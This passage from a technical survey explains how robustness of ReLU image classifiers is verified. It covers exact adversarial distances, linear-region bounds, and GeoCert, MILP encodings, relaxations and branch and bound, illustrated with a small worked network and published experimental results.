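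Exact distances also avoid the overfitting problem. Carlini and colleagues repeated their measurements on a network trained with adversarial examples. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. A better attack could not change this result for those cases, though it could have changed any row of the LeNet table.

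Marro and Lombardi (2023) made a much larger comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They tested nine small networks per dataset, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran seven attacks and used MIPVerify to find the exact ℓ∞ distances. The table shows how far the average distance each attack found exceeded the exact average.

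| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from all seven | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 10.98% | 19.36% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.52% | 10.67% |
| DeepFool | 21.59% | 6.11% |
| Signed gradient, with a search over step sizes | 44.43% | 31.80% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

Combining attacks gave much better estimates than using one, and the ranking of single attacks changed with the dataset. The averages behind these comparisons exclude about 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, for which MIPVerify could not establish the exact distance. Marro and Lombardi found that the combined estimate rose almost in proportion to the exact distance, so a simple correction could remove much of the error, though it gives no guarantee for an individual image.

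None of these percentages can be assumed to hold for ILP. DeepFool seems the most similar method, but unlike ILP it can cross into other regions. ILP may do better than DeepFool when the nearest adversarial example is in the region ILP searches, and much worse when it is not. The results also don't show how good the 2016 baseline was, because the L-BFGS attack was not among the seven attacks.

Other attacks also miss adversarial examples, which lowers the measured frequency. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the paper that introduced MIPVerify, counts the test images for which each method finds an adversarial example within a fixed radius. Even with a limit of 20 minutes per image, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for more images than PGD did on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network in the comparison.

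A more recent paper, *E-Globe* (2026), instead fixes the size of the box and looks for the lowest value of the quantity being verified, such as the correct label's lead over another label. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, PGD's upper bounds on this minimum were often more than 0.2 too high, while those from the paper's own method were within 0.005. These errors are in the network's output, so they cannot be converted into distances without knowing how steeply the output changes.

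ILP could be tested directly with UG100, a dataset in which Marro and Lombardi released their networks along with exact and approximate adversarial examples. Running ILP on the same images would give the ratio of ρ̂ to ρ for each one. Searching first for the second-highest label alone and then for every wrong label would also separate the two sources of error.

Such a test would cover only small networks. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers to estimate the largest safe radius for each image, but found that the verifiers needed too much computation to give dependable results for their convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. Exact distances may therefore be hard to obtain for a classifier like the 23-layer network-in-network, which leaves no reference value for its 61.5%.

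## Guarantees from the region's size, and searches over further regions

ILP ignores every input outside the linear region of the reference input, so it can show that a box is safe only if the whole box lies inside that region. Knowing the size of the region therefore turns ILP's estimate into a two-sided bound on the true robustness ρ. In ordinary networks the regions are too small for this bound to be very useful, so some researchers have trained networks to have larger regions, and others have searched more than one region.

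### The largest box inside the region

Let r be the radius of the largest ℓ∞ box around x₀ that fits inside x₀'s linear region. The box must not cross any boundary where a ReLU's pre-activation ẑ is zero.

If no coordinate changes by more than t, a pre-activation with the gradient g changes by at most t‖g‖₁. One corner of the box produces exactly this change in the direction of the boundary. The box therefore stays on the correct side if and only if t‖g‖₁ ≤ |ẑ|. The largest radius that satisfies this condition for every ReLU is

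r = min |ẑ| / ‖g‖₁ over all ReLUs.

The minimum excludes ReLUs whose pre-activations have zero gradient, because those pre-activations are constant throughout the region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* proves the formula for other norms too. For the ℓ₂ norm, which most experiments on region size use, the gradient's ℓ₂ norm replaces its ℓ₁ norm.

In the example network at the reference input (0, 0), h₁ has pre-activation 4 and gradient (1, 1), which gives the ratio 4/2 = 2. For h₂, the pre-activation is −0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives 0.5/1 = 0.5. The radius r is the smaller ratio, 0.5, and the box touches the line x₁ = 0.5, where h₂ switches on.

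Computing a gradient for every ReLU takes the most computation. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, do this without the usual backward pass. They fix the activation pattern, which makes every pre-activation an affine function of the input. They then feed in an all-zero input and, for each coordinate, an input that is 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the pre-activations for the all-zero input from the others gives all the derivatives. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 inputs, which a graphics processor can handle in parallel.

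### A two-sided bound on the true robustness

Suppose that ILP has searched for every wrong label, so that ρ̂ is the distance to the nearest adversarial example in the region. An adversarial example inside the region is at least ρ̂ away from x₀, and one outside it is more than r away. Since ρ̂ is also never below ρ, as the section on incompleteness showed,

min(r, ρ̂) ≤ ρ ≤ ρ̂.

If ρ̂ ≤ r, the two ends are equal and ILP's estimate is exact. In the example, r = 0.5 and ρ̂ = 1.5, so the bound is 0.5 ≤ ρ ≤ 1.5. The true value is 0.75.

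This lets ILP justify the answer "holds". The property holds in a box of radius ε if ε ≤ r and ε < ρ̂, and it is violated if ε ≥ ρ̂. For the example network, these conditions settle every radius up to 0.5 and every radius of 1.5 or more. For a radius of 1, the answer is still "unknown".

The bound also says something when ILP's linear program has no solution. At the reference input (−3, −3), both ReLUs of the example network are off and the region contains no wrongly labelled input. The pre-activation of h₁ is −2 there, which gives 2/2 = 1, and that of h₂ is −3.5, which gives 3.5. So r is 1, and ρ must be at least 1. (The nearest adversarial example is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of 3.75.)

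The guarantee holds only if the search covers every wrong label. In the three-label version of the example, r is also 0.5. Searching for both wrong labels gives ρ̂ = 0.5, which is exact because it equals r. Searching only for the label with the second-highest score gives 1.5. In another network, that shortcut could give an estimate smaller than r, which would look exact even though a different wrong label had a nearer adversarial example.

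The lower bound does not need a linear programming solver. Let d be the distance found in ILP's first round, which is the correct label's lead over a wrong label divided by the ℓ₁ norm of that lead's gradient, minimized over the wrong labels. If d ≤ r, the solution of that round lies inside the region, so ILP stops there with ρ̂ = d. If d > r, then ρ̂ is also greater than r, because later rounds can only increase the distance. In both cases min(r, ρ̂) = min(r, d). *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* states its theorem in terms of d for this reason. The solver only improves the upper bound, and only when the estimate isn't already provably exact.

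For images, the nearest point on a boundary may have pixel values outside the valid range. Considering only valid images can increase the distance to the boundary, and in the same paper this raised the lower bounds by 20% on average. This distance has no simple formula, but it can be found quickly by solving a convex problem in one variable.

### How small the regions of ordinary networks are

Lee and colleagues measured the regions around the 10,000 MNIST test images in a four-layer network, trained either in the ordinary way or with their method, ROLL (robust local linearity). The radii in the table are for the largest ℓ₂ ball around an image that fits inside its region. The constant C is a setting of ROLL.

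| Training | Test accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius | Different regions among the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The ℓ∞ radius r cannot exceed the ℓ₂ radius, because a box contains the ball of the same radius. For half of the images in the ordinary network, r is therefore at most about 0.0006. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is less than a sixth of one grey level. Bastani and colleagues were interested in changes of up to 20 grey levels, so for a typical image the guarantee covers almost none of that range.

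In the ordinary network, no two test images shared a region, which shows only that there are at least 10,000 regions. This is compatible with the much lower counts of Hanin and Rolnick, who found that a straight line crosses about as many regions as the network has units, because a 784-dimensional input space can contain far more regions than a single line crosses. Lee and colleagues argue that a count over the whole input space would reveal little about the inputs that matter, so they count regions among data points. The number of different activation patterns is an upper bound on this count, and the number of different derivative matrices is a lower bound. The two bounds were close enough for the paper to report a single figure.

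### Training networks to have larger regions

To enlarge a region, training has to increase |ẑ|/‖g‖ for the ReLUs whose boundaries are close. ROLL does this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty for each ReLU is

‖g‖₂² + C max(0, 1 − |ẑ|),

and training averages it over all the ReLUs. Its first term favours small gradients, and its second favours pre-activations at least 1 away from zero. With C = 0.25, the median radius grew about 15-fold at the same accuracy. With C = 1 it grew about 50-fold at the cost of one percentage point of accuracy, and some images of 1s and 7s ended up in the same region.

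Lee and colleagues wanted stable gradients because people use gradients to explain a network's decisions. This aim differs from robustness, since the function can be steep even on a large region. Their method also works for an 18-layer ResNet with about 270,000 inputs, using an approximate penalty that relies on a random sample of the input coordinates. But computing the radius took too much computation for that network, so they compared gradients at sampled points instead.

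The maximum margin regularizer (MMR) from *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* aims directly at the two-sided bound. In the notation used above, its penalty is

max(0, 1 − r/γ₁) + max(0, 1 − d/γ₂),

where the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how far away the region's boundary and the decision boundary should be. The distance d counts as negative for an image with the wrong label, so the penalty also discourages mistakes. The table shows the share of test images for which d ≤ r, which makes the ℓ₂ distance provably exact. All the networks in it have 1,024 hidden units.

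| Dataset | Hidden layers | Exact, ordinary training | Exact, MMR | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 1.51% |
| German traffic signs | 1 | 1.12% | 99.73% | 12.27% | 11.15% |
| German traffic signs | 10 | 0.14% | 94.86% | 11.28% | 12.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.61% | 10.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.04% | 9.90% | 10.53% | 11.73% |

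(The paper's own table has 99.97% for the first traffic-sign network, but its text counts 12,596 images out of 12,630, which is 99.73%.)

The method can make one linear region sufficient for nearly every image, but it did so on only one of the datasets. On convolutional networks, MMR produced exact distances for at most 0.09% of the images, probably because r is a minimum over all the ReLUs and convolutional networks have many of them.

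Enlarging the regions mattered more for the guarantees than moving the decision boundary away. For the ten-layer traffic-sign network, the average lower bound on ρ was 0.12 when the penalty included only the distance d, and 0.64 when it included both terms.

The exact distances provided a check on the Carlini–Wagner attack for the one-layer traffic-sign network. The attack's distance was at least 10% too long for 18.5% of the images, and 235% too long in the worst case. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the region-based calculation took 1,701.

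The region's size does not give the best available lower bound, even after MMR training. On the one-layer MNIST network it averaged 0.22, and a method by Wong and Kolter that over-approximates the network's outputs gave 0.69. Larger regions also help other verification methods, because fewer ReLUs can switch inside a given box. On an ordinary convolutional MNIST network, MIPVerify took almost 2,000 minutes for 1,000 images and settled only 1% of them within the time limit. On networks trained with MMR, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%. But MMR training can reduce accuracy. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, MMR for the ℓ∞ norm raised the test error from 24.6% to 34.6%.

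### GeoCert: visiting regions in order of distance

If the region around x₀ is too small, we can cross its nearest boundary and repeat the calculation on the other side. In an appendix to the MMR paper, searching up to five neighbouring regions this way raised the average lower bound for the one-layer MNIST network from 0.22 to 0.29. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) extends the MMR paper's bound from a single region to any number of regions. Its method, GeoCert, is complete and continues until it finds ρ.

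GeoCert works with facets, the flat pieces that bound a region. It also treats the part of the decision boundary inside a region as a facet. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the distance from x₀ to each facet of its region and put the facets in a queue.
2. Take the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop and return its distance, which is ρ.
4. Otherwise, enter the region on the other side, add that region's facets to the queue and go back to step 2.

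Computing each distance requires a linear program for the ℓ∞ norm or a quadratic program for the ℓ₂ norm. The formula |ẑ|/‖g‖ can underestimate the distance to a facet, because it measures the distance to the whole plane containing the facet, and the facet may cover only a distant part of that plane.

In the example network, GeoCert needs to enter only one further region:

| Nearest facet in the queue | Distance | What follows |
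|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.5, where h₂ switches on | 0.5 | ρ is at least 0.5, and the search continues beyond the facet |
| 3x₁ + x₂ = 3, the decision boundary with h₂ on | 0.75 | ρ = 0.75 |

When the search stops, ILP's solution is still in the queue at a distance of 1.5.

GeoCert's result is correct because of the order of the queue. A straight line from x₀ to an adversarial example passes through a series of facets, each no further away than the example. When the next facet in the queue is at distance t from x₀, GeoCert has already visited every region that comes closer than t. The current distance is therefore always a lower bound on ρ, and a user who stops the search early still has a valid guarantee. There are finitely many regions, so the search finds the exact value of ρ given enough time.

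If GeoCert orders its search by distance alone, it has to visit every region that the box of radius ρ reaches. To reduce this number, Jordan and colleagues use a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Given this limit, a facet where the correct label has a large lead must be far from the decision boundary, so GeoCert can leave it until later.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on very small networks that distinguish 1s from 7s. For exact ℓ∞ distances, GeoCert took 1.3 seconds per image on a network with 70 hidden units and 4.0 seconds on one with 40, while MIPVerify took 0.9 and 0.7 seconds respectively. For the ℓ₂ norm, neither method finished within five minutes on a network with 60 hidden units, but GeoCert had the larger lower bound in every case they considered. That comparison is somewhat unfair to MIPVerify, because it tested only radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. For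 one image, GeoCert's bound was 1.356 and MIPVerify's was 1.0, the highest it could report below 2.

### Fast Geometric Projections: replacing the programs with formulas

GeoCert spends much of its time solving an optimization problem for each facet. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using the distance to the whole plane containing the facet. This distance is never larger than the distance to the facet itself, so a search based on it may visit unnecessary regions but does not miss any necessary ones.

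The method checks whether the network is robust within a given radius ε. In each region, it tests whether the plane of the decision boundary is closer than ε to the input. If not, it queues every unvisited neighbour whose boundary plane is closer than ε. When the queue is empty, the answer is "robust". If the decision plane is closer than ε, the method runs the network on the nearest point of that plane. If this point has a wrong label or lies on the decision boundary, the answer is "not robust". Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

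For the example network and a radius of 0.7, the decision plane of the first region is at distance 1, which is outside the radius. The plane where h₂ switches on is at distance 0.5, so the search continues into the region beyond it. The decision plane there is at distance 0.75, also outside the radius, and the queue is then empty, so the search returns "robust". With a radius of 0.8, the search reaches the decision plane at distance 0.75, tests the point (0.75, 0.75) and returns "not robust".

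The "unknown" answers come from planes that extend beyond their region. In the earlier network with one input, the formula around x₀ = 0 predicts a label change at x = 2, but that point is outside the region and still has the correct label. For a radius of 2.5 the method therefore returns "unknown", although the nearest adversarial example is at x = 3. ILP's linear program would show that the first region contains no adversarial example, and Fromherz and colleagues mention solving such programs as a slower way to make their method complete. They also found that checking the rest of the queue after an inconclusive test roughly halved the "unknown" answers, because the search often reached a real adversarial example later.

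The table shows how many of 100 images each method settled, with an ℓ₂ radius of 0.25 and a limit of two minutes per image.

| Network | Training | Fast Geometric Projections | GeoCert | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | Adversarial | 95 | 91 | 67 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 units | Adversarial | 60 | 27 | 0 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 units | Adversarial | 60 | 20 | 0 |
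| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 units | MMR | 93 | 50 | 0 |

On the smallest network, the median time was 0.012 seconds for Fast Geometric Projections, 11 seconds for GeoCert and 97 seconds for MIPVerify. But on the nine-layer MNIST network, with only 180 hidden units, Fast Geometric Projections ran out of time for 37 images. It handled 2,000 units only after MMR training had enlarged the regions. With a different training method that keeps ReLUs from switching, it gave a definite answer for all 100 images on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.1, but the network was both correct and provably robust on only 27 of them.

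The advantage is smaller for the ℓ∞ norm, which ILP uses. At a radius of 0.01, Fast Geometric Projections returned "unknown" for four to eight of the 100 images on each of the six networks. ERAN, a verifier that over-approximates the network and falls back on an integer program when necessary, reached a definite answer for all 100 images on every network. Fromherz and colleagues explain that several points of a plane can be equally close to the input in the ℓ∞ norm. Their method tests only one of these points, which may not be an adversarial example even if another is.

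### Sampling regions near known adversarial examples

GeoCert and Fast Geometric Projections search outwards from x₀, so the number of regions limits how far they can search. The attack in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* searches where adversarial examples close to x₀ are likely to be, but gives no lower bound. It starts with an adversarial example from DeepFool and first solves ILP's problem in the region containing x₀, usually with the ℓ₂ norm. It then picks random points near the best adversarial examples found so far and solves the same problem in the regions containing those points, still minimising the distance from x₀.

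To avoid getting stuck in one place, the attack keeps ten adversarial examples, including some up to 1.5 times as far away as the best one, and samples around all of them. With the published settings, it examines at most 1,531 regions. Random points are more likely to fall in large regions, so the limited number of linear programs covers more of the input space.

For the example network, DeepFool returns (1, 1). Solving the linear program in that point's region gives (0.75, 0.75), the nearest adversarial example. But the attack cannot prove that this is the nearest, because an unvisited region might contain a closer one. Like ILP, it therefore gives only an upper bound on ρ.

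On two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, the attack's bound equalled the exact ℓ₂ distance for all 50 test images. DeepFool's distances were 12% and 14% too long on average. The attack took at most two seconds per image, while the integer program took more than 1,000 seconds. No exact distances are available for the larger networks, which had up to 10,240 hidden units. On those, the attack's perturbations were shorter on average than the Carlini–Wagner attack's in 16 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

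Repeating the search six more times on 79 images where the Carlini–Wagner attack had done clearly better produced a shorter perturbation than Carlini–Wagner's for 24 of them. The results were still improving at that point, so it is hard to know when to stop sampling.

The version by Croce and colleagues runs on networks with more than 2.8 million units, far more than GeoCert can handle. It solves each quadratic program only to moderate accuracy and never stores its constraint matrix, which would be too large. It also records the activation patterns it has already examined to avoid repeating a region. However, 400 or 500 regions are a tiny fraction of those in a network this large.

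### Sherlock: a local linear program and a global integer program

Sherlock, the tool from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), searches inside some linear regions and checks all the others. It computes the highest and lowest values that a single-output network can produce on a given set of inputs. If that output is the correct label's lead and the set is a box around x₀, a lowest value above zero means the property holds.

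Liu and colleagues describe alternating local and global searches. The local search starts from a sampled input and improves the bound within a linear region. The global search looks for any input in the set that improves the bound by a fixed amount. If one exists, the local search continues from it; otherwise, the bound is within that amount of the true value.

Suppose we want the lowest output of the example network in the box of radius 1, with a step of 0.1. In the region of (0, 0), the lowest value is 0.5, at (0.5, 1). The global search then looks for an output of 0.4 or less and finds, for instance, (1, 0), where the output is 0. In that input's region, the lowest value is −1, at (1, 1). No input in the box gives −1.1 or less, so the search ends. The minimum is between −1.1 and −1, and the property is violated.

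The local step takes little compute because it fixes the activation pattern, as ILP does. The global step solves a mixed-integer linear program for the whole network, which provides the guarantee but limits how large the network can be. The paper that introduced Sherlock lists faster alternatives to this program as future work.

### DeepSoI: a random search over activation patterns

A linear program for a single region has no solution if the region contains no adversarial example, and that failure gives no hint about where to look next. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replace it with a problem whose result measures how far the values are from those of a real network. They start with a convex relaxation, which allows a ReLU's output z to be larger than max(ẑ, 0), and add up the violations. For a ReLU, the violation is

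min(z, z − ẑ).

The violation is zero if z is the correct output and positive if z is too large. For example, the point from the triangle relaxation with ẑ = 0 and z = 1 has a violation of 1. If the violations of all ReLUs sum to zero, the solution is a real input with a wrong label.

The minimum makes this sum hard to minimise, but choosing one of the two terms for each ReLU makes it linear. Each set of choices corresponds to an activation pattern, with z for a ReLU that is off and z − ẑ for one that is on. DeepSoI searches randomly over these choices and, for each one it tries, minimises the resulting linear sum by solving a linear program over the relaxation.

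If we choose the pattern of x₀ and the sum reaches zero, the solution satisfies exactly the constraints that ILP would impose. For a ReLU that is on, z = ẑ and z ≥ 0 imply ẑ ≥ 0. For one that is off, z = 0 and z ≥ ẑ imply ẑ ≤ 0. ILP requires these conditions from the start, whereas DeepSoI tries to meet them by reducing the sum and can change the pattern as it does so.

A sum of zero proves that the property is violated, but a random search that never reaches zero doesn't prove that the property holds, because an untried pattern might succeed. Wu and colleagues therefore also run DeepSoI inside a complete search that splits the problem into cases, where it guides the search towards counterexamples and helps decide which ReLU to split on next.

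## Complete verification with integer variables and branch and bound

GeoCert and similar methods need their own rule for choosing the next linear region. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) makes each ReLU's on/off status a variable δ, which leaves that choice to a general-purpose solver. ILP's linear program is the special case in which every δ is fixed at its value for the reference input.

### One large constant for every ReLU

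ILP describes a ReLU with the equality z = δẑ, which is no longer linear once δ is a variable. NSVerify, which Lomuscio and Maganti introduced in 2017, uses four inequalities and a large constant M instead:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ ẑ + M(1 − δ), z ≤ Mδ.

If δ = 0, the first and last inequalities force z to be 0, and the second then requires ẑ ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and third force z to equal ẑ, and the first then requires ẑ ≥ 0. These are the two branches of the exact encoding. The remaining inequality is ẑ ≥ −M when δ = 0 and z ≤ M when δ = 1. Neither has any effect as long as every pre-activation stays between −M and M.

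If M is too small, the leftover inequalities remove inputs from the search. In the example network, the pre-activation of h₁ reaches 8 at a corner of the box of radius 2 around (0, 0), so M should be at least 8. The table shows the effect of smaller values.

| M | Inputs that remain | Nearest adversarial example found | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The whole box | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| 5 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
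| 4 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (1.5, −1.5) | 1.5 |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 | None | – |

With M = 3, the program excludes even the reference input, where h₁ is 4. A solver would find no adversarial example and wrongly report that the property holds for a radius of 2. The points found with M = 4 and M = 5 are real adversarial examples, but they are too far away. Setting M too small turns a complete method into a restriction with the same weakness as ILP, and the solver's output does not reveal the error.

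A very large M causes a different problem, because solvers accept values of δ that are within a small tolerance of a whole number. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and M is a million, the solver can treat δ = 0.00001 as 0, meaning the ReLU is off, while z ≤ Mδ still allows the ReLU to output up to 10.

### Separate bounds for each ReLU

MIPVerify replaces M with a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation:

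z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − δ), z ≤ uδ.

The argument for the two values of δ is the same as before. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is on throughout the box, so z = ẑ. If u is at most 0, it is always off, so z = 0. Only the remaining ReLUs, whose bounds have opposite signs, need an integer variable.

On the box of radius 2, h₁ has a pre-activation between 0 and 8, so it is always on. The pre-activation of h₂ lies between −2.5 and 1.5, so h₂ is the only undecided ReLU. The program is to minimise t subject to

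−t ≤ x₁ ≤ t, −t ≤ x₂ ≤ t, t ≤ 2,

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 4,

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x₁ − 0.5, h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.5 + 2.5(1 − δ), h₂ ≤ 1.5δ,

6 − h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0, and δ = 0 or 1.

h₂ is off at the reference input, so setting δ = 0 gives ILP's linear program, whose answer is 1.5. Setting δ = 1 gives the linear program for the neighbouring region, where the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.75. The true robustness is the smaller of these distances, 0.75.

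The same relationship holds for any ReLU network. When every δ is fixed at its value for x₀, the inequalities reduce to ILP's equalities and sign constraints. The only difference is that the integer program also restricts x to the box where the bounds are valid, so it excludes any ILP solution outside that box.

### Computing the bounds

Interval arithmetic finds l and u with the least computation by taking the worst case of each term separately. To find the smallest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of every term with a positive weight and the upper bound of every term with a negative one. The result is exact in the first layer because the input coordinates can vary independently. In later layers, it can combine values that never occur together.

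The earlier variant of the example network with the output 6 − h₁ + h₂ shows this. On the box of radius 1, h₁ lies between 2 and 6 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives 6 − 6 + 0 = 0 as the lower bound on the output. But h₁ = 6 requires x₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 requires x₁ ≤ 0.5, so the two can't occur together, and the true minimum is 0.5. A linear program that includes x₁ as a variable finds this value, but it needs a solver call for each bound.

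MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for ReLUs that could still be either on or off. It stops tightening a ReLU's bounds as soon as one of them shows that the ReLU is always on or always off, since a tighter bound would not simplify the mixed-integer program further.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* also gives an encoding for the maximum of several values, which covers max pooling. Each candidate has a 0/1 variable, and exactly one must be 1. A candidate can be dropped if its upper bound is no higher than another candidate's lower bound. Suppose four values lie in the ranges 3 to 5, 0 to 2, 1 to 4 and −1 to 3. The first is always at least 3, so the second and fourth cannot exceed it, and only the first and third need variables.

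The same encoding lets a single program search over all the wrong labels, because an input is misclassified when the highest score among them exceeds the correct label's score. This removes the second source of error in Bastani and colleagues' estimates, which comes from choosing only one target label.

### The triangle relaxation

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the integer program becomes an ordinary linear program. For a given ẑ, a suitable δ exists exactly when

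z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, and z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation that Ehlers proposed in 2017, described in the section on the encoding. Its upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u).

Since the triangle contains every real behaviour of the ReLU, the lowest output in the relaxed program is never above the network's true minimum. A positive minimum therefore proves that the property holds. In the example, take a box of radius ε between 0.5 and 2. The relaxed output 2 − x₁ − x₂ − 2h₂ is lowest at the corner (ε, ε), where the upper edge of the triangle meets the graph and h₂ is ε − 0.5. The minimum is

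2 − 2ε − 2(ε − 0.5) = 3 − 4ε,

which is positive for every ε below 0.75. For radii up to 0.5, h₂ is always off and the output is at least 1. The relaxation thus certifies every radius below the true robustness, without a single integer variable.

The relaxation sometimes allows violations that the network never produces. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical hidden units, a and b, which both compute max(x, 0). If the output is y = 0.25 + a − b, the units cancel and y is always 0.25. But the relaxation treats the two units separately, so at x = 0 it allows a = 0 and b = 0.5, which gives an apparent violation with y = −0.25.

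A proof of robustness from the relaxation is therefore reliable, but the network may still be robust when the relaxation fails to find one. ILP, in contrast, can miss adversarial examples, but the ones it finds are real. Running both on the same image gives a lower bound on ρ from the relaxation and an upper bound from ILP, which are 0.75 and 1.5 in the example.

The lower bounds can be far below the true distances on trained networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compares several incomplete verifiers with the exact ℓ∞ distances on small MNIST networks. The best certified lower bound was less than half the true distance, so a network that tolerated changes of 0.1 could be certified only up to about 0.05. A verifier usually gives better bounds for networks trained to suit it.

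### Branch and bound

Trying every combination of 0s and 1s would require up to 2ᵏ linear programs for k undecided ReLUs. Branch and bound uses the relaxation to avoid most of them. To minimise the distance, it proceeds as follows:

1. Let every undecided δ take any value between 0 and 1, and solve the resulting linear program.
2. If the program has no solution, or its minimum is no lower than the distance of the best adversarial example so far, discard this branch.
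3. If every δ in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution is a real adversarial example. Record it and close the branch.
4. Otherwise, pick a δ with a fractional value, make one branch with δ = 0 and one with δ = 1, and repeat the procedure on each.

In the example with the box of radius 2, the first relaxation gives a distance of 0.18, with δ about 0.55. The solver then splits on δ. The branch δ = 1 gives a real adversarial example at distance 0.75, and the branch δ = 0 gives 1.5, which is no improvement. In a larger network, discarding a branch near the start also discards every activation pattern that begins with the same choices.

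The bounds l and u determine how much the relaxation adds. The next table gives the first relaxation's lower bound on ρ for different bounds on h₂.

| Bounds on the pre-activation of h₂ | Origin | First lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| −8 and 8 | One constant, M = 8 | 0 |
| −2.5 and 1.5 | Box of radius 2 | 0.18 |
| −2 and 1 | Box of radius 1.5 | 0.375 |
| −1.5 and 0.5 | Box of radius 1 | 0.6 |

ILP could help a complete method here. The solver can ignore adversarial examples farther away than ILP's estimate of 1.5, so it can shrink the box from 2 to 1.5 before it starts. The network also mislabels the rejected point (1, 1), so the solver can shrink the box further, to 1.

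For the network with two identical units, splitting on b alone is enough to remove the false alarm. If b is off, then x ≤ 0 and y = 0.25 + a, which is at least 0.25. If b is on, then b = x, and since a is at least x, y is again at least 0.25.

The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs, even though some examples are much easier. In practice users set a time limit, and a complete method that reaches it returns "unknown". Unlike an incomplete method, it can settle more cases when given more time. If a solver stops early while minimising the distance, the best adversarial example found so far gives an upper bound on ρ, and the lowest relaxed minimum among the open branches gives a lower bound.

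### The first large experiments

In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) used an integer program to find the largest perturbation that a classifier tolerates, which is the quantity ILP estimates. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, they computed bounds by interval arithmetic but used the same constant in both directions, −M and M. NSVerify and Sherlock did the same. None of the earlier MILP verifiers had public code, so the MIPVerify experiments estimated the older designs' performance by removing one feature at a time from MIPVerify.

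The test used a convolutional MNIST classifier and a radius of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Mean number of branches examined | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs for all bounds | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Bounds for all valid images, not only the box | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
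| Same constant in both directions | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3% |

(The third version also needed about an hour once, to compute bounds that it could reuse for every image.)

The last change made verification about 1,300 times slower. With −M and M as bounds, every ReLU appears undecided, even one that never switches in the box. This may explain why most of the extra time went into computing bounds. In the full version, the median number of branches was zero, so the solver never split for at least half of the images.

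The number of undecided ReLUs predicted the running time much better than the size of the network did.

| MNIST network | Training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs, mean | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Certified bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200 | PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
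| One layer of 500 | Certified bounds, another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

"Certified bounds" means that training minimised an upper bound on the loss under the worst perturbation. The first two networks have identical architectures, but training with adversarial examples from PGD left more than four times as many ReLUs undecided. The bounds also ruled out no wrong labels in advance for the network with 500 ReLUs, compared with almost seven of the nine for the large convolutional network.

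For the small convolutional network with certified training, MIPVerify reached a definite answer for every MNIST test image at radius 0.1. It found that exactly 4.38% were misclassified or had an adversarial example within the radius, while PGD had found 4.11%. For a network of the same design at radius 0.4, the figures were 48.98% and 39.22%. This error rate is similar to Bastani and colleagues' adversarial frequency, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* credits them with the idea.

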